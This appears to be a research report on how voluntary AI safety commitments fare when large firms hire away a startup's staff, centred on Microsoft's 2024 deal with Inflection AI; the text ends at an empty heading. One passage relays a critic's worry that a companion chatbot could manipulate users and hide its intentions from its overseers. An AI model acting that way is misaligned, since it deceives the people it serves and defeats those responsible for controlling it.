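# What happens to AI safety commitments when large technology firms hire away a startup's staff

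## Hire-and-license deals and the safety promises AI companies make

A hire-and-license deal is an arrangement in which a large technology firm hires a startup's founders and key staff and pays to license its technology, without buying the startup. The startup survives as a legal entity, with its name, its products and any staff who stay or join later. Microsoft set the pattern for the artificial intelligence (AI) industry in March 2024 with Inflection AI, the maker of the chatbot Pi. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June and Google with Character.AI in August, and Meta followed in June 2025 with a variant involving Scale AI. Most of the companies in these deals had publicly and voluntarily promised governments that they would test their AI models for dangerous behaviour or explain how they would handle severe risks. Governments collected these promises from individual companies,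 so when a deal moves most of a company's staff to another firm, it can be unclear who, if anyone, still has to keep the company's promise.

### How the deals differ from a purchase

In a merger or ordinary acquisition, the buyer takes control of the company, including its contracts, debts and staff. Silicon Valley has long had a version of this called the acquihire, in which the buyer mainly wants the engineers. Fridman (2026) points out in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* that US merger law treats an acquihire exactly like any other acquisition, because only the motive differs. In an asset purchase, the buyer takes title to things the company owned, such as equipment or patents, but doesn't acquire the company itself. Ordinary recruitment moves only an employee, and the old employer gets no money for the loss.

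A hire-and-license deal has features of all of these, which is why commentators often call it a reverse acquihire. Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025) describe the usual sequence, in which the founders and engineers resign together, the large firm (the receiving firm) immediately hires them, and it then pays what is left of the startup (the remaining company) for a non-exclusive licence. The remaining company still owns the technology and may license it to others. Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for the licence and $30 million for agreeing not to sue over the hiring.

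The fee is large for a licence if the receiving firm mostly wants people. Hutchinson (2026) argues in *The Rise of the Pracquisition* that it serves to buy off investors, who might otherwise accuse the founders and the board of breaching their duties by leaving. The fee lets the board present the transaction as a real sale of rights. If she is right, the receiving firm may have no particular plans for the startup's models.

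The deals differ in how many employees move and whether the larger firm acquires shares. About two-thirds of Adept's employees went to Amazon, by Fridman's account, but only about a quarter of the staff of Covariant, a robotics startup that Amazon approached in August 2024. Meta did acquire shares in Scale AI, paying the company about $14 billion for a 49% stake, but it did not gain control. Broughman and colleagues still class this deal with the others because Scale's chief executive and some of its top technical staff left for Meta as part of it.

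Scholars disagree about why firms use hire-and-license deals. Hutchinson stresses speed. The Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify US antitrust agencies of sufficiently large acquisitions and to wait, initially up to thirty days, before closing. Significant investigations now average nearly a year. A hire-and-license deal needs no merger agreement and, as the parties read the law, no filing. Broughman and colleagues reject time and money as the explanation. Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Scale were each worth at least $1 billion, none was about to fold, and deals of that size would have justified the cost of a formal purchase, so they conclude that the aim was to get around antitrust law. They also quote a *New York Times* report that executives at Meta and Scale worried about attracting regulators. The two explanations overlap, because most of the time these deals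 save is time that merger review would have taken, so a firm would choose the same structure for either reason.

It is unsettled whether the structure escapes the Act. Fridman argues that the know-how of a startup's staff is an asset like any other and that firms should have to report its acquisition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation of the Inflection deal but had published no finding by May 2026. According to Mondaq's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson indicated in January 2026 that the agency was watching such deals more closely, but he declined to offer a single rule for when a talent deal becomes a reportable acquisition.

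The motive that matters more for safety promises is that the hiring firm can leave parts of the startup behind. Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* summarises a panel at which one speaker described the deals as "coordinated hiring events" that let buyers avoid the startup's liabilities and unwanted assets. One such asset might be a consumer chatbot that is expensive to run. A voluntary safety promise, to the extent that it is an obligation at all, also stays with the startup unless the rules of successor liability apply. Those rules determine when a buyer of assets takes on the seller's obligations, and they may not cover a deal in which, on paper, nobody bought the assets.

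### What a deal can pull apart

Before a deal, the startup that signed a safety promise employs the people who carry it out. They red-team the models, which means deliberately trying to make them behave harmfully, and write the reports. The startup also owns the models that the promise covers and runs the products through which the public uses them. A merger keeps all of this together under a new owner, but a hire-and-license deal can separate the signatory, the staff, the models and the products from one another.

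The company that signed the safety commitment remains, sometimes with almost no staff. Haekens (2026), in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*, counts two employees who stayed at Inflection. The staff who were hired away now work under the receiving firm's policies and owe nothing under the old promise, since they never signed it as individuals. Both companies can end up with the models, because a non-exclusive licence lets the receiving firm use the technology while the remaining company keeps its own copy. Each can then modify, deploy or shelve what it has. The products usually stay with the remaining company, whose staff may not have built them and may not know how their predecessors tested them.

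How much this matters depends on what the companies promised. Two sets of commitments are relevant, and differences in their wording determine what remains of each after a deal.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies agreed to a set of voluntary commitments with the US government. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the fact sheet, which lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Scale AI, joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

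The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. Signatories agree to red-team major new models before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect the weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) of unreleased systems. They also agree to reward outsiders who report flaws, to make AI-generated audio and images identifiable, and to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The last two concern research on societal risks and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

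The companies took on these commitments "immediately" and intend them to hold until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presents the arrangement as a stopgap, calling it "an important bridge to government action". That may be why the drafters included no clause on what happens if a signatory's structure changes in the meantime.

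The commitments that mention particular models have a narrow scope, which changed between the two rounds. The July text applies them only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every serious model released since is in scope. If it means the time of release, a model is in scope only if it beats every rival's, and most signatories will rarely or never have one that does. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version, instead compares a new model with the signatory's own most advanced one. This suits smaller developers better, but after a hire-and-license deal the remaining company may never beat the best model its departed team built, in which case nothing it releases is in scope.

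Products already on the market get even less protection. The duties to red-team and report arise when a company releases a significant new model, so neither applies to a chatbot that keeps running on an old model, whoever runs it.

Some of the commitments do not depend on models. The companies commit "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children, all of which apply equally to a company that has stopped training models. These commitments are also the hardest to check. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used the companies' public documents to score the sixteen signatories. They found this part of the commitments exceptionally broad and asked what would count as satisfactory protection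 of children. They also found that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor whether the companies did what they had said.

### The Seoul commitments

The second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, dates from the AI Seoul Summit of 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) reports that sixteen organisations had agreed to it, including Microsoft and Inflection, which had made its deal with Microsoft two months earlier. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows one later revision, on 7 February 2025, which added organisations. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, a Chinese startup from which staff reportedly moved to Alibaba.

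| Company | White House commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | Not a signatory |
| 01.AI | Not a signatory | February 2025 |
| Adept | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |
| Character.AI | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 |

Unlike the White House commitments, these came with a deadline. Each signatory was to publish a safety framework, a document on how it deals with severe risks, by the AI summit in France in February 2025. That left 01.AI a matter of days. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has no expiry date. It requires signatories to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. They must also set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and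 explain how they will keep models below them. If they cannot, they promise in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promise to assign roles and "sufficient resources" to this work, and to be open about how they do it.

Neither the White House texts nor the Seoul text contains a clause on a change of ownership, the departure of staff or a change of business. The closest is a provision in the Seoul text that signatories' "approaches" to meeting the commitments may evolve and that signatories will publish any updates with their reasons. This could be stretched to cover a company that gives up building large models, but it concerns how a signatory meets the commitments, and a company with no relevant models may well think it has no approach left to update. The promise to assign sufficient resources does not specify what happens when the people who made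 up those resources resign on the same day.

### How a promise can run out of things to apply to

The Seoul signatories commit to developing and deploying "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly. Under the commitments, frontier AI means general-purpose models and systems that can handle many different kinds of task and are at least as capable as the most advanced models. Every mention of models in the commitments refers only to frontier models.

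A startup might sign the commitments as a developer of frontier models, then lose its research team in a hire-and-license deal and turn to, say, selling software that runs on other firms' models. Its duties to assess risks, set thresholds and halt development would still exist, but with no frontier models, it would have nothing to apply them to. It would not have broken a promise or had to withdraw from the list of signatories. The same thing can happen more slowly to a company that keeps training models but falls behind, because the definition of a frontier model changes as the industry's best models improve.

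The duty to publish a framework is harder to dismiss on these grounds. The text names the organisations and gives a date, with no exception for those that have no frontier models by then. On a strict reading, such a company still had to publish something, even if only a page saying that it had stopped building frontier models and what it would do if it started again. On a lenient reading, it did not, because a framework for managing nonexistent models would be pointless. The strict reading seems better for any company that signed after its team had left, since it knew its situation and signed anyway.

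A company can even get full marks for a safety commitment that requires nothing of it. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 14 of the 16 companies got full marks for making AI-generated audio and images identifiable, many of them "vacuously" because they made no audio or image models. The average score on this commitment was 92.2% across all 16 companies and 83.9% among the seven that made such models. The researchers are open about the vacuous scores, but a reader who sees only a company's score cannot tell whether it did the work or made no such models.

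### What can happen to a promise after a deal

A startup's safety promise transfers if the receiving firm takes it on through some identifiable act, such as a public statement, a contract term, or a safety framework that expressly covers the licensed models or the incoming team's work. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had all signed the White House commitments before their deals, and Inflection had signed the same eight commitments as Microsoft. But Microsoft's commitments concern its own models, and would have covered them if Inflection had never existed. Inflection's promises about its own products did not pass to Microsoft just because both firms had signed.

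A promise lapses if it stops having any practical effect although nobody has withdrawn it. The remaining company may have no models left that the promise covers, or the promise may cover only future releases, and the company never makes any. If the company keeps releasing frontier models but skips the testing it promised, it has breached the promise rather than let it lapse, even if it blames the deal.

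Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a promise transferred, lapsed or is still in force. A government list that still names the company proves only that it once signed. Part of the problem is missing documents, and part is that outsiders may stop monitoring a startup that no longer seems important, so they cannot tell whether a silent company is keeping its promise.

Finally, staff may bring their safety practices to a new employer even if it does not take on the startup's promises. Engineers who built a testing routine at a startup may rebuild it there, and a founder who cared about how a chatbot handles distressed users may continue to do so. This could do more for safety than formally transferring a promise that nobody enforces. It is also the hardest outcome to establish, since the new employer may already have had similar practices. The public has no claim to these practices,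 because the employer can drop them without telling anyone.

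## What Inflection AI promised and what Microsoft took in March 2024

Inflection AI made four sets of public safety promises between July 2023 and May 2024. It made the first three as a well-funded startup under its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and the last in Seoul, nine weeks after Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and most of his staff.

Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. The company trained its own models and in May 2023 released Pi, a chatbot designed more as a companion and confidante than as a work tool. Inflection's safety staff therefore had to worry about how Pi spoke to people in distress, as well as the dangers common to all large models, such as helping people make weapons.

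### Promises before the deal

Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* appeared on 21 July 2023, the day the White House announced the company's commitments. Inflection highlighted three of them. Its safety team and outside experts would red-team its models, it would be open about what its product, Pi, could not do, and it would share what it learned about dangerous capabilities with governments and other companies. Inflection was already doing part of this by keeping a public list of Pi's known limitations. The company also mentioned a forthcoming paper on the safety of its systems and called for a legal ban on chatbots in electioneering.

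An outsider could learn little from this about how Inflection decided whether a model was safe. In August 2023 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, commented under Leong's *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?* (2023) that Inflection "doesn't seem to have a safety plan or realize it needs one". His main complaint was that the company had not engaged with misalignment, the possibility that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. He thought Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were much better prepared for it.

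Two months later, Inflection wrote down a plan at the British government's request. Ahead of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the government had asked leading companies for safety policies in nine areas, ranging from model testing to the control of training data. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) links to seven replies, including Inflection's. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* gives Friday 27 October as the publication date, but Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) is dated 30 October, three days later.

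Inflection seems to have made its third set of promises on 30 October, the day President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The company welcomed the order as that day's news in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct for developing advanced AI*. The G7 governments drew up the voluntary code, which asks developers to take eleven actions. Inflection listed them and wrote "we support them all". Supporting an action is weaker than promising to take it, although the company also wrote that the code "commits us" to establishing and upholding the highest standards.

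One of the eleven actions is to find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after a system is on the market. Unlike the White House duties to test and report, this action therefore covers a chatbot such as Pi even if the company never updates the model.

### The October 2023 policy

Inflection's frontier safety policy is the most useful of its documents for judging the company later, because it describes particular teams, routines and publications. An outsider could check at least seven of the policy's promises with some cooperation from the company.

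| What Inflection promised | When it applied |
|---|---|
| An independent in-house safety team would review models and could block a launch | Before each launch |
| The safety team would monitor suspicious activity around the clock | As long as the product ran |
| Safety documentation would accompany each new model | At each release |
| The company would publish an in-depth technical safety paper | "Next milestone", no date |
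| It would open its bug bounty more widely to the public | By the end of 2023 |
| It would publish research on the psychology and sociology of personal AI | "As we enter 2024" |
| It would widen expert red-teaming, including for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Already under way, no end date |

Inflection AI's most ambitious promise was about its safety team. The company wrote that the team did not answer to any product or technical team and could delay a launch or scrap a feature even if colleagues objected. A model that failed its evaluations could not be released. To keep a promise like this, a company needs enough staff to separate safety reviewers from the developers whose work they review. To check it, an outsider would need to see how the team was organised, and preferably an example of a launch it had stopped, because a company can call a team independent even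 if the team never overrules anyone.

The monitoring promise included what Inflection called "tripwire" systems, which alerted on-call safety staff when a user seemed to be systematically trying to defeat Pi's safeguards. The staff could then block the user or apply a temporary fix. For red-teaming, the company had already brought in mental health professionals to test how its models handled difficult conversations, and it had looked into whether the models posed a biosecurity risk. The bug bounty, a scheme that invites outsiders to report flaws, was a closed pilot that covered ordinary security holes and weaknesses in the model itself, such as new kinds of prompt that could get past its safeguards.

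Two of the seven promises had a deadline or something close to one, and both fell due before Microsoft's deal. Inflection was to open the bounty by 31 December 2023, eleven weeks before the announcement, and the research on psychology was due at about the same time. If Inflection missed either, the loss of its staff in March cannot be the reason. The launch reviews and documentation are instead required for each new release. Monitoring is the only promise in the table that needed staff every day, including after the deal.

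Other parts of the policy are hard to check. The company described its security as competitive with the best in the field but withheld the details for security reasons. It also promised that its lawyers and chief executive would together review all training data. This review was a real control while Suleyman was chief executive and took an interest. After he left, the review depended on his successor and on whether the company still had lawyers.

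The policy also gives an incomplete answer to the UK government's question about "responsible capability scaling", meaning how a company manages risk as its models become more powerful. Inflection said it would increase the size of its models in phases and check that they were safe at each step. It described the checks only in general terms, as evaluations and red-teaming before launch, and set no level of capability or risk at which it would stop. The Seoul commitments later required companies to set such thresholds, so the October policy as written could not have served as the safety framework that Inflection promised in May 2024.

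### How reviewers missed it

The late publication had a lasting effect, because the two groups that promptly reviewed the companies' policies left Inflection's out.

The more systematic review came from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared the policies with 42 practices the government had recommended. For each practice, a company got two points if its policy met the standard, one if it might, and none if it did not. At least two of the fifteen researchers scored each item independently.

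| Company | Share of best practice met |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Amazon | 58% |
| Meta | 48% |

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored the six companies that had published on 27 October. Inflection has no score, so readers can't use the review to compare the policy its staff left behind with the one they moved to. The reviewers praised Microsoft's security but took off points on capability scaling, because Microsoft had only referred to a policy that OpenAI was still writing. Of the six companies, only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. Inflection would probably have lost points on capability scaling too, but might have done better on red-teaming, where it had specific things to report.

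The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an existential danger, published the other review. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Nate Soares judged all the policies he looked at inadequate. He wrote in a footnote that Inflection was a "late addition" that he and his colleague Matthew Gray would not review.

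Gray read the policy soon afterwards. In a comment on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, he wrote that Inflection said the right things about red-teaming and security but did not seem to be grappling with the risks of its own product. He argued that an AI built to understand human psychology and change how people think could also be good at manipulating them and at hiding its intentions from the people supposed to control it. He found no sign that the policy included research on that danger. Another commenter doubted that the danger was specific to Inflection, since any model that learns from huge numbers of books will learn a great deal about people.

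The objection weakens Gray's claim that companion chatbots are unusually likely to escape control, but it does less to answer his point about the policy. Inflection had thought about vulnerable users, as its work with mental health professionals shows, and it promised research on how years of companionship with an AI might affect people. All of this concerned Pi's effect on users when the model behaved as intended, whereas Gray was asking what would happen if it did not. Stein-Perlman had made much the same complaint in August, and the policy had not addressed it.

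Soares and Gray acknowledged a limit of both reviews. Soares wrote that companies' written answers matter less than what they do, and Gray found little to evaluate in a policy unless a company gave an obviously bad answer. Even a perfect score in October would have shown only that Inflection had described good practices.

### The five parts of the deal

Most public information about the deal's terms comes from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British merger regulator. The CMA asked for comments in April 2024, opened a formal inquiry on 16 July, cleared the deal on 4 September and published the full text of its decision on 24 October (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). The decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), describes five arrangements.

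Microsoft made job offers to all of Inflection's employees, and the vast majority accepted. Nadella (2024), in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, told Microsoft's staff that Suleyman and Simonyan would form a new organisation, Microsoft AI, to work on the Copilot assistant and the company's other consumer AI products. Suleyman became its chief executive and Simonyan its chief scientist.

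Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement. The licence appears not to cover anything the remaining company developed later, although the CMA has redacted some of the rights it grants. In a separate agreement, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft over the hiring. Microsoft required this waiver before making the job offers.

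The other two arrangements helped the remaining company keep going. Microsoft increased the line of credit it had already given Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend it. It also agreed to have some of the people it had hired give Inflection ad hoc engineering and technical support for a transition period. Microsoft also took over computing clusters, the large groups of chips used to train and run models, though the regulator did not need this fact to reach its conclusion.

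The CMA removed every sum from its published decision, so the decision does not confirm the press figures of $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver. Those figures also leave out the credit. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that investors, who had put more than $1.5 billion into Inflection, would be "made whole", citing an anonymous source who declined to say how or when. The two reported payments total $650 million, less than half of what the company had raised, so they cannot have repaid every investor in full on their own. Microsoft was one of those investors, as was Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board and stayed on Inflection's.

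The published decision omits the sums of money involved, the number of people who received offers, the number who moved, the length of the transition support and the size of the remaining company. OODA Loop's *Inflection AI reveals new team and plan to embed emotional AI* (2024), which summarises a report by the technology outlet VentureBeat, puts the number who went to Microsoft at about 70.

For the safety promises, the most important omission from the regulator's decision is the list of jobs held by the staff who moved to Microsoft. The regulator says they had "a wide range of roles" but redacts the examples, except for a reference to supporting functions. Its description of Inflection's staff before the deal covers software engineers, product designers, managers, recruiters and administrators, but does not mention a safety team. The decision therefore does not show whether the people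 who reviewed launches and answered the tripwire alerts went to Microsoft. Few, if any, could have stayed at Inflection, since almost nobody did. But Microsoft told the regulator that some employees had taken jobs elsewhere, and safety staff may have been among them.

### Had Microsoft hired people or taken over a business?

The CMA can review a deal only if two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. British law defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business, so it need not be a company. Microsoft argued that it had not acquired an enterprise.

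Microsoft argued to the regulator that employees and a licence are inputs any firm can obtain on the open market. It said that each employee had chosen to resign and had accepted an individual offer, which did not depend on how many others accepted. According to Microsoft, it had bought the licence only so that the new hires could use what they knew without being sued, and Inflection still owned its technology and could sell it to anyone. It also said that the hires now worked only on Microsoft's own projects and that it had no interest in a second chatbot or in Pi's users.

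Microsoft also described Inflection's business as a free chatbot, which demonstrated the technology, and a service for companies, which was meant to pay for it. Microsoft had continued neither. In August 2024, Inflection announced that it would limit free use of Pi while it built its service for business customers. Microsoft sent the announcement to the regulator as further evidence that Pi's future lay with Inflection.

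The CMA answered by looking at the arrangements' combined effect. It relied on a Supreme Court case about the cross-Channel ferry operator SeaFrance, which depended on the difference between buying assets and buying a business that uses them. A buyer has acquired a business if it gets more than it could have by hiring people and buying equipment separately, and if the extra value exists because those people and assets had already been working together.

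In the CMA's view, Microsoft had gained that extra value because Inflection's team arrived with shared projects, priorities and ways of working, and could start on Microsoft's products immediately. AI models go out of date quickly unless people keep improving them, so a development team's know-how is worth more than the technology it has already produced. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence.

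The employees resigned individually, but their move appears to have been coordinated. Microsoft and Inflection had signed a letter of intent on 1 March, more than two weeks before the announcement, in which they made commitments aimed at keeping the team together, though the details are redacted. Before anyone received an offer, Inflection had also agreed in a waiver not to object to the hiring. Inflection's new staff needed help from the people who had just left, which suggests that the ability to run the business had left with them.

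Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave some support to this reasoning on the day of the announcement. Fortune's *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder* (2024) quotes him saying that for AI products "the post-training step may be everything". Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its initial data, and it includes much of what makes a chatbot refuse a dangerous request or respond gently to an upset user. This work was a speciality of the Inflection team. If Nadella was right, the most valuable thing Microsoft obtained was the team's skill in shaping how models behave, including some skill in making them safe.

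The regulator also applied its conclusion when it measured market share. It attributed visits to Pi before the deal to the business that had moved to Microsoft, although Pi itself had stayed with the company still called Inflection. It treated that company as a third party.

The CMA has the better argument about the development of models and chatbots. A firm has done more than recruit when it obtains nearly a whole team, a licence to everything the team has made and a promise that nobody will sue. Microsoft's argument is stronger on the running of Pi, which stayed with Inflection, along with its users and their data. Half of the October 2023 policy, red-teaming and launch reviews, concerned developing models, so the people who knew how to do that work had mostly joined Microsoft. The other half, monitoring, concerned a product in use, so the need for it stayed at Inflection.

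The CMA did not have to consider that division, because its job was to protect competition. It cleared the deal after finding that Pi was too small to matter to its rivals. In February 2024 Pi had less than 5% of British web visits to the 14 chatbots in the data, and ranked tenth among them. The CMA also found that competitors could readily copy many of the features Inflection was developing if customers came to value them. Even if a regulator finds that a business has moved to another firm for the purposes of merger control, the business's voluntary promises have not necessarily moved too.

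### Safety in the published terms

The published terms contain no safety promise. In its 56-page decision, the CMA does not mention the White House commitments, the October 2023 policy or the G7 code. The word "safety" appears only in a list of ways to compare AI models and in a competitor's remark about what matters in a chatbot.

Redactions hide part of the licence, part of the waiver and most of the details of the transition support. There may also have been other agreements, since the regulator introduced its list with the word "included". Still, it seems unlikely that the redacted text commits Microsoft to honouring Inflection's promises. Regulators redact such documents mainly to protect commercial secrets, and if Microsoft had agreed to keep another firm's public safety promises, it would have had good reason to say so publicly.

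Any practical help with safety most likely came through the transition support. According to a footnote in the decision, this support was meant to keep something running, but its name is redacted. If it was Pi, former Inflection engineers at Microsoft may have temporarily helped maintain the systems used to detect misuse. That would have made users safer during the handover, but it would not have made Microsoft responsible for Inflection's promise or let users know who was handling problems.

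Inflection AI publicly kept one set of policies through the deal. In *The new Inflection*, its announcement of the change, the company told users that Pi would see no immediate changes and that its privacy and data policies "remain in place and unchanged". Those policies covered what the company did with users' data, not testing models before launch or watching for misuse.

### Signing at Seoul after the team had left

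Microsoft announced the deal on 19 March 2024, and Inflection named Sean White, who had led research and development at Mozilla, as its new chief executive the same day. Inflection AI's *Redefining the Future of AI* introduced the first three members of his management team on 20 May. Vibhu Mittal, who had worked on early versions of Google Translate, became head of technology. Ted Shelton came from the consulting firm Bain to run operations, and Ian McCarthy became head of product. None of the three had a safety title, though a larger company might also make its technology chief responsible for safety.

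Inflection joined the Seoul commitments the next day, 21 May. On 22 May, Business Insider's *Inflection AI has a new game plan after Mustafa Suleyman defected* (2024) reported that the team had 12 people and planned to hire more engineers, and that Inflection was moving from consumer chatbots to emotionally intelligent ones for companies.

When Inflection made the Seoul commitments, which included publishing a safety framework by February 2025, Microsoft had already hired away the people who would have written it. The remaining company accepted that deadline knowing how few people it had. The deal could weaken the White House commitments and the October 2023 policy, since Inflection had made those while it still had its original staff.

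It is less clear why Inflection signed. The new management may have meant to build frontier models again, since it still owned Inflection-2.5, the old team's latest model, and planned to offer it to other companies. A startup looking for business customers also had an obvious interest in appearing on a government list beside Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and signing placed no immediate burden on it. Or the signature may have been largely routine. Inflection had taken part in the White House and Bletchley exercises, and officials preparing the next summit may simply have invited the same companies again. The published list doesn't show who agreed for each company or when, so it isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

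The explanations differ in what they imply about good faith, but under any of them the company had too few people to do what it had promised. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours. A team of 12 would need over a third of its staff just to meet the most literal reading of the October monitoring promise. On-call shifts, contractors or the support from Microsoft could have reduced the burden. An independent safety team would have been harder to arrange, because in a company that small the people who review a model are likely to have helped build it.

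The signature also made it harder for Inflection to disown its older promises. The remaining company had joined a list of frontier AI developers under the Inflection name, and its place there rested largely on what the old team had built. Having claimed that continuity when it was useful, the company could not easily deny it when asked about the safety team or the bug bounty. One could still argue that the promises lapsed when the team left, and that the Inflection of May 2024 was a new company using the old name. The CMA's finding that the original business now belonged to Microsoft gives that argument some support.

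## What became of Inflection's promises after the deal

Inflection AI survived the loss of its team and still runs Pi, but it shows little sign of having kept the promises that outsiders can check. Several were already overdue when Microsoft hired the staff, so the deal can't explain all of the failures. The company has since published new safety rules for Pi, at least one of them to comply with a California law.

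### The remaining company

Pi had a modest but devoted following when its makers left. In *Inflection-2.5* (2024), the launch post for the old team's last model, Inflection AI claimed a million daily and six million monthly users. The average conversation lasted 33 minutes, and one in ten lasted more than an hour. Pi was free, so long conversations used expensive computing power and brought in no money.

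Sean White, who replaced Suleyman as chief executive, turned the company towards business customers and tried to make Pi cheaper to run. Vibhu Mittal, his head of technology, describes the attempt in *Little by Little, a Little Becomes a Lot* (2025). The new managers removed Pi from WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal and kept only the web and mobile versions. Many of the most loyal users moved to Inflection's own apps, where they found they could talk to Pi aloud. People say more than they type, so costs fell less than Mittal had hoped.

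On 26 August 2024 White announced a limit on free messages, to begin in the following months. In *The Future of Pi* he said Pi would stay free and the vast majority of users would be unaffected. He told Axios that he expected to limit people sending "many, many messages a minute" for hours at a time (*Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot*, 2024). Users could also now export their conversations and take them to another chatbot.

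White presented the cap as a way to save resources for the business product. But the heaviest users of a companion chatbot may include the people who depend on it most. In October 2023, Inflection had promised to publish research on how years of such companionship affect people, which would have helped in deciding how to limit these users. White's post doesn't mention any such research.

Inflection released its business product on 7 October 2024. It ran on a new system called Inflection 3.0, and customers could own their adapted version of the model and run it on their own computers (White 2024, *Introducing Inflection for Enterprise*). Outside developers could also pay to build on Inflection's model.

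In November 2024 White said that Inflection would stop competing to build the next generation of AI models. He qualified this in March 2025 in Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*. He said Inflection would not join the race to build systems with 500,000 or a million chips, but was still producing "state-of-the-art" models larger than its earlier ones. Mittal wrote the same month that the company had bought two startups, resumed training and nearly finished a new family of models.

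Inflection returned to the consumer market on 21 July 2026, when it announced Inflection AI Labs, a programme of public experiments and research, and its first product, Pi Journeys (Inflection AI, 2026). This version of Pi is meant to help people through changes such as becoming a parent or caring for a relative, and it takes their contacts and relationships into account. The ordinary Pi gained a better memory and tools for reminders and shopping.

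It is less clear whose models Pi now uses. A job advert that May, Inflection AI's *Staff Engineer, Agentic* (2026), described Pi as powered by the company's own foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses. In July the company referred only to "custom fine-tuned models". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, and a company can fine-tune its own model or one that somebody else has published. If Inflection has switched to other firms' models, it can still test how Pi behaves, but it may know little about how those firms trained and tested the models.

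### The promises one by one

Most of the promises in the table come from the October 2023 safety policy. "Overtaken" means events left a promise with nothing to apply to. "Apparently not kept" means the due date passed without any public sign that Inflection had done what it promised.

| Promise | Due | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety paper | "Forthcoming" in July 2023, no date | No sign of publication | Apparently not kept |
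| Bug bounty open to the public | End of 2023 | No sign of a public scheme | Apparently not kept |
| Research on the psychology and sociology of personal AI | Start of 2024 | No sign of publication | Apparently not kept |
| Safety documentation for Inflection-2.5 | 7 March 2024 | Launch post reports only capabilities | Apparently not kept |
| Safety documentation for Inflection 3.0 | 7 October 2024 | None in the launch post | Apparently not kept |
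| Seoul safety framework | February 2025 | None by December 2025 | Not kept |
| White House report on each major new model | At release, if the model beat the industry's best | Inflection-2.5 scored below GPT-4, and the company later left the race | Overtaken |
| Independent safety team able to block a launch | Before each launch | A safety team existed in December 2025, but its powers are not public | Cannot be determined |
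| Round-the-clock monitoring | Every day | Automated checks and some human review, with no stated hours | Cannot be determined |
| Wider expert red-teaming | Under way in October 2023 | Among the duties in a 2026 job advert, with no published results | Cannot be determined |
| Review of all training data by lawyers and the chief executive | Before use | A 2025 notice describes other checks | Cannot be determined |
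| Public list of Pi's known limitations | Continuous | Only general warnings in the current terms of service | Cannot be determined |

No promise in the table is marked "kept", partly because the last five mostly concern Inflection's internal conduct, and the company may have honoured some of them without telling anyone. The missing paper, bug bounty and research are stronger evidence of unkept promises, because Inflection had promised to make all three public, and people can't submit reports to a bounty they can't find. An obscure or deleted page could still prove that one of the three existed.

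### Promises that were already late

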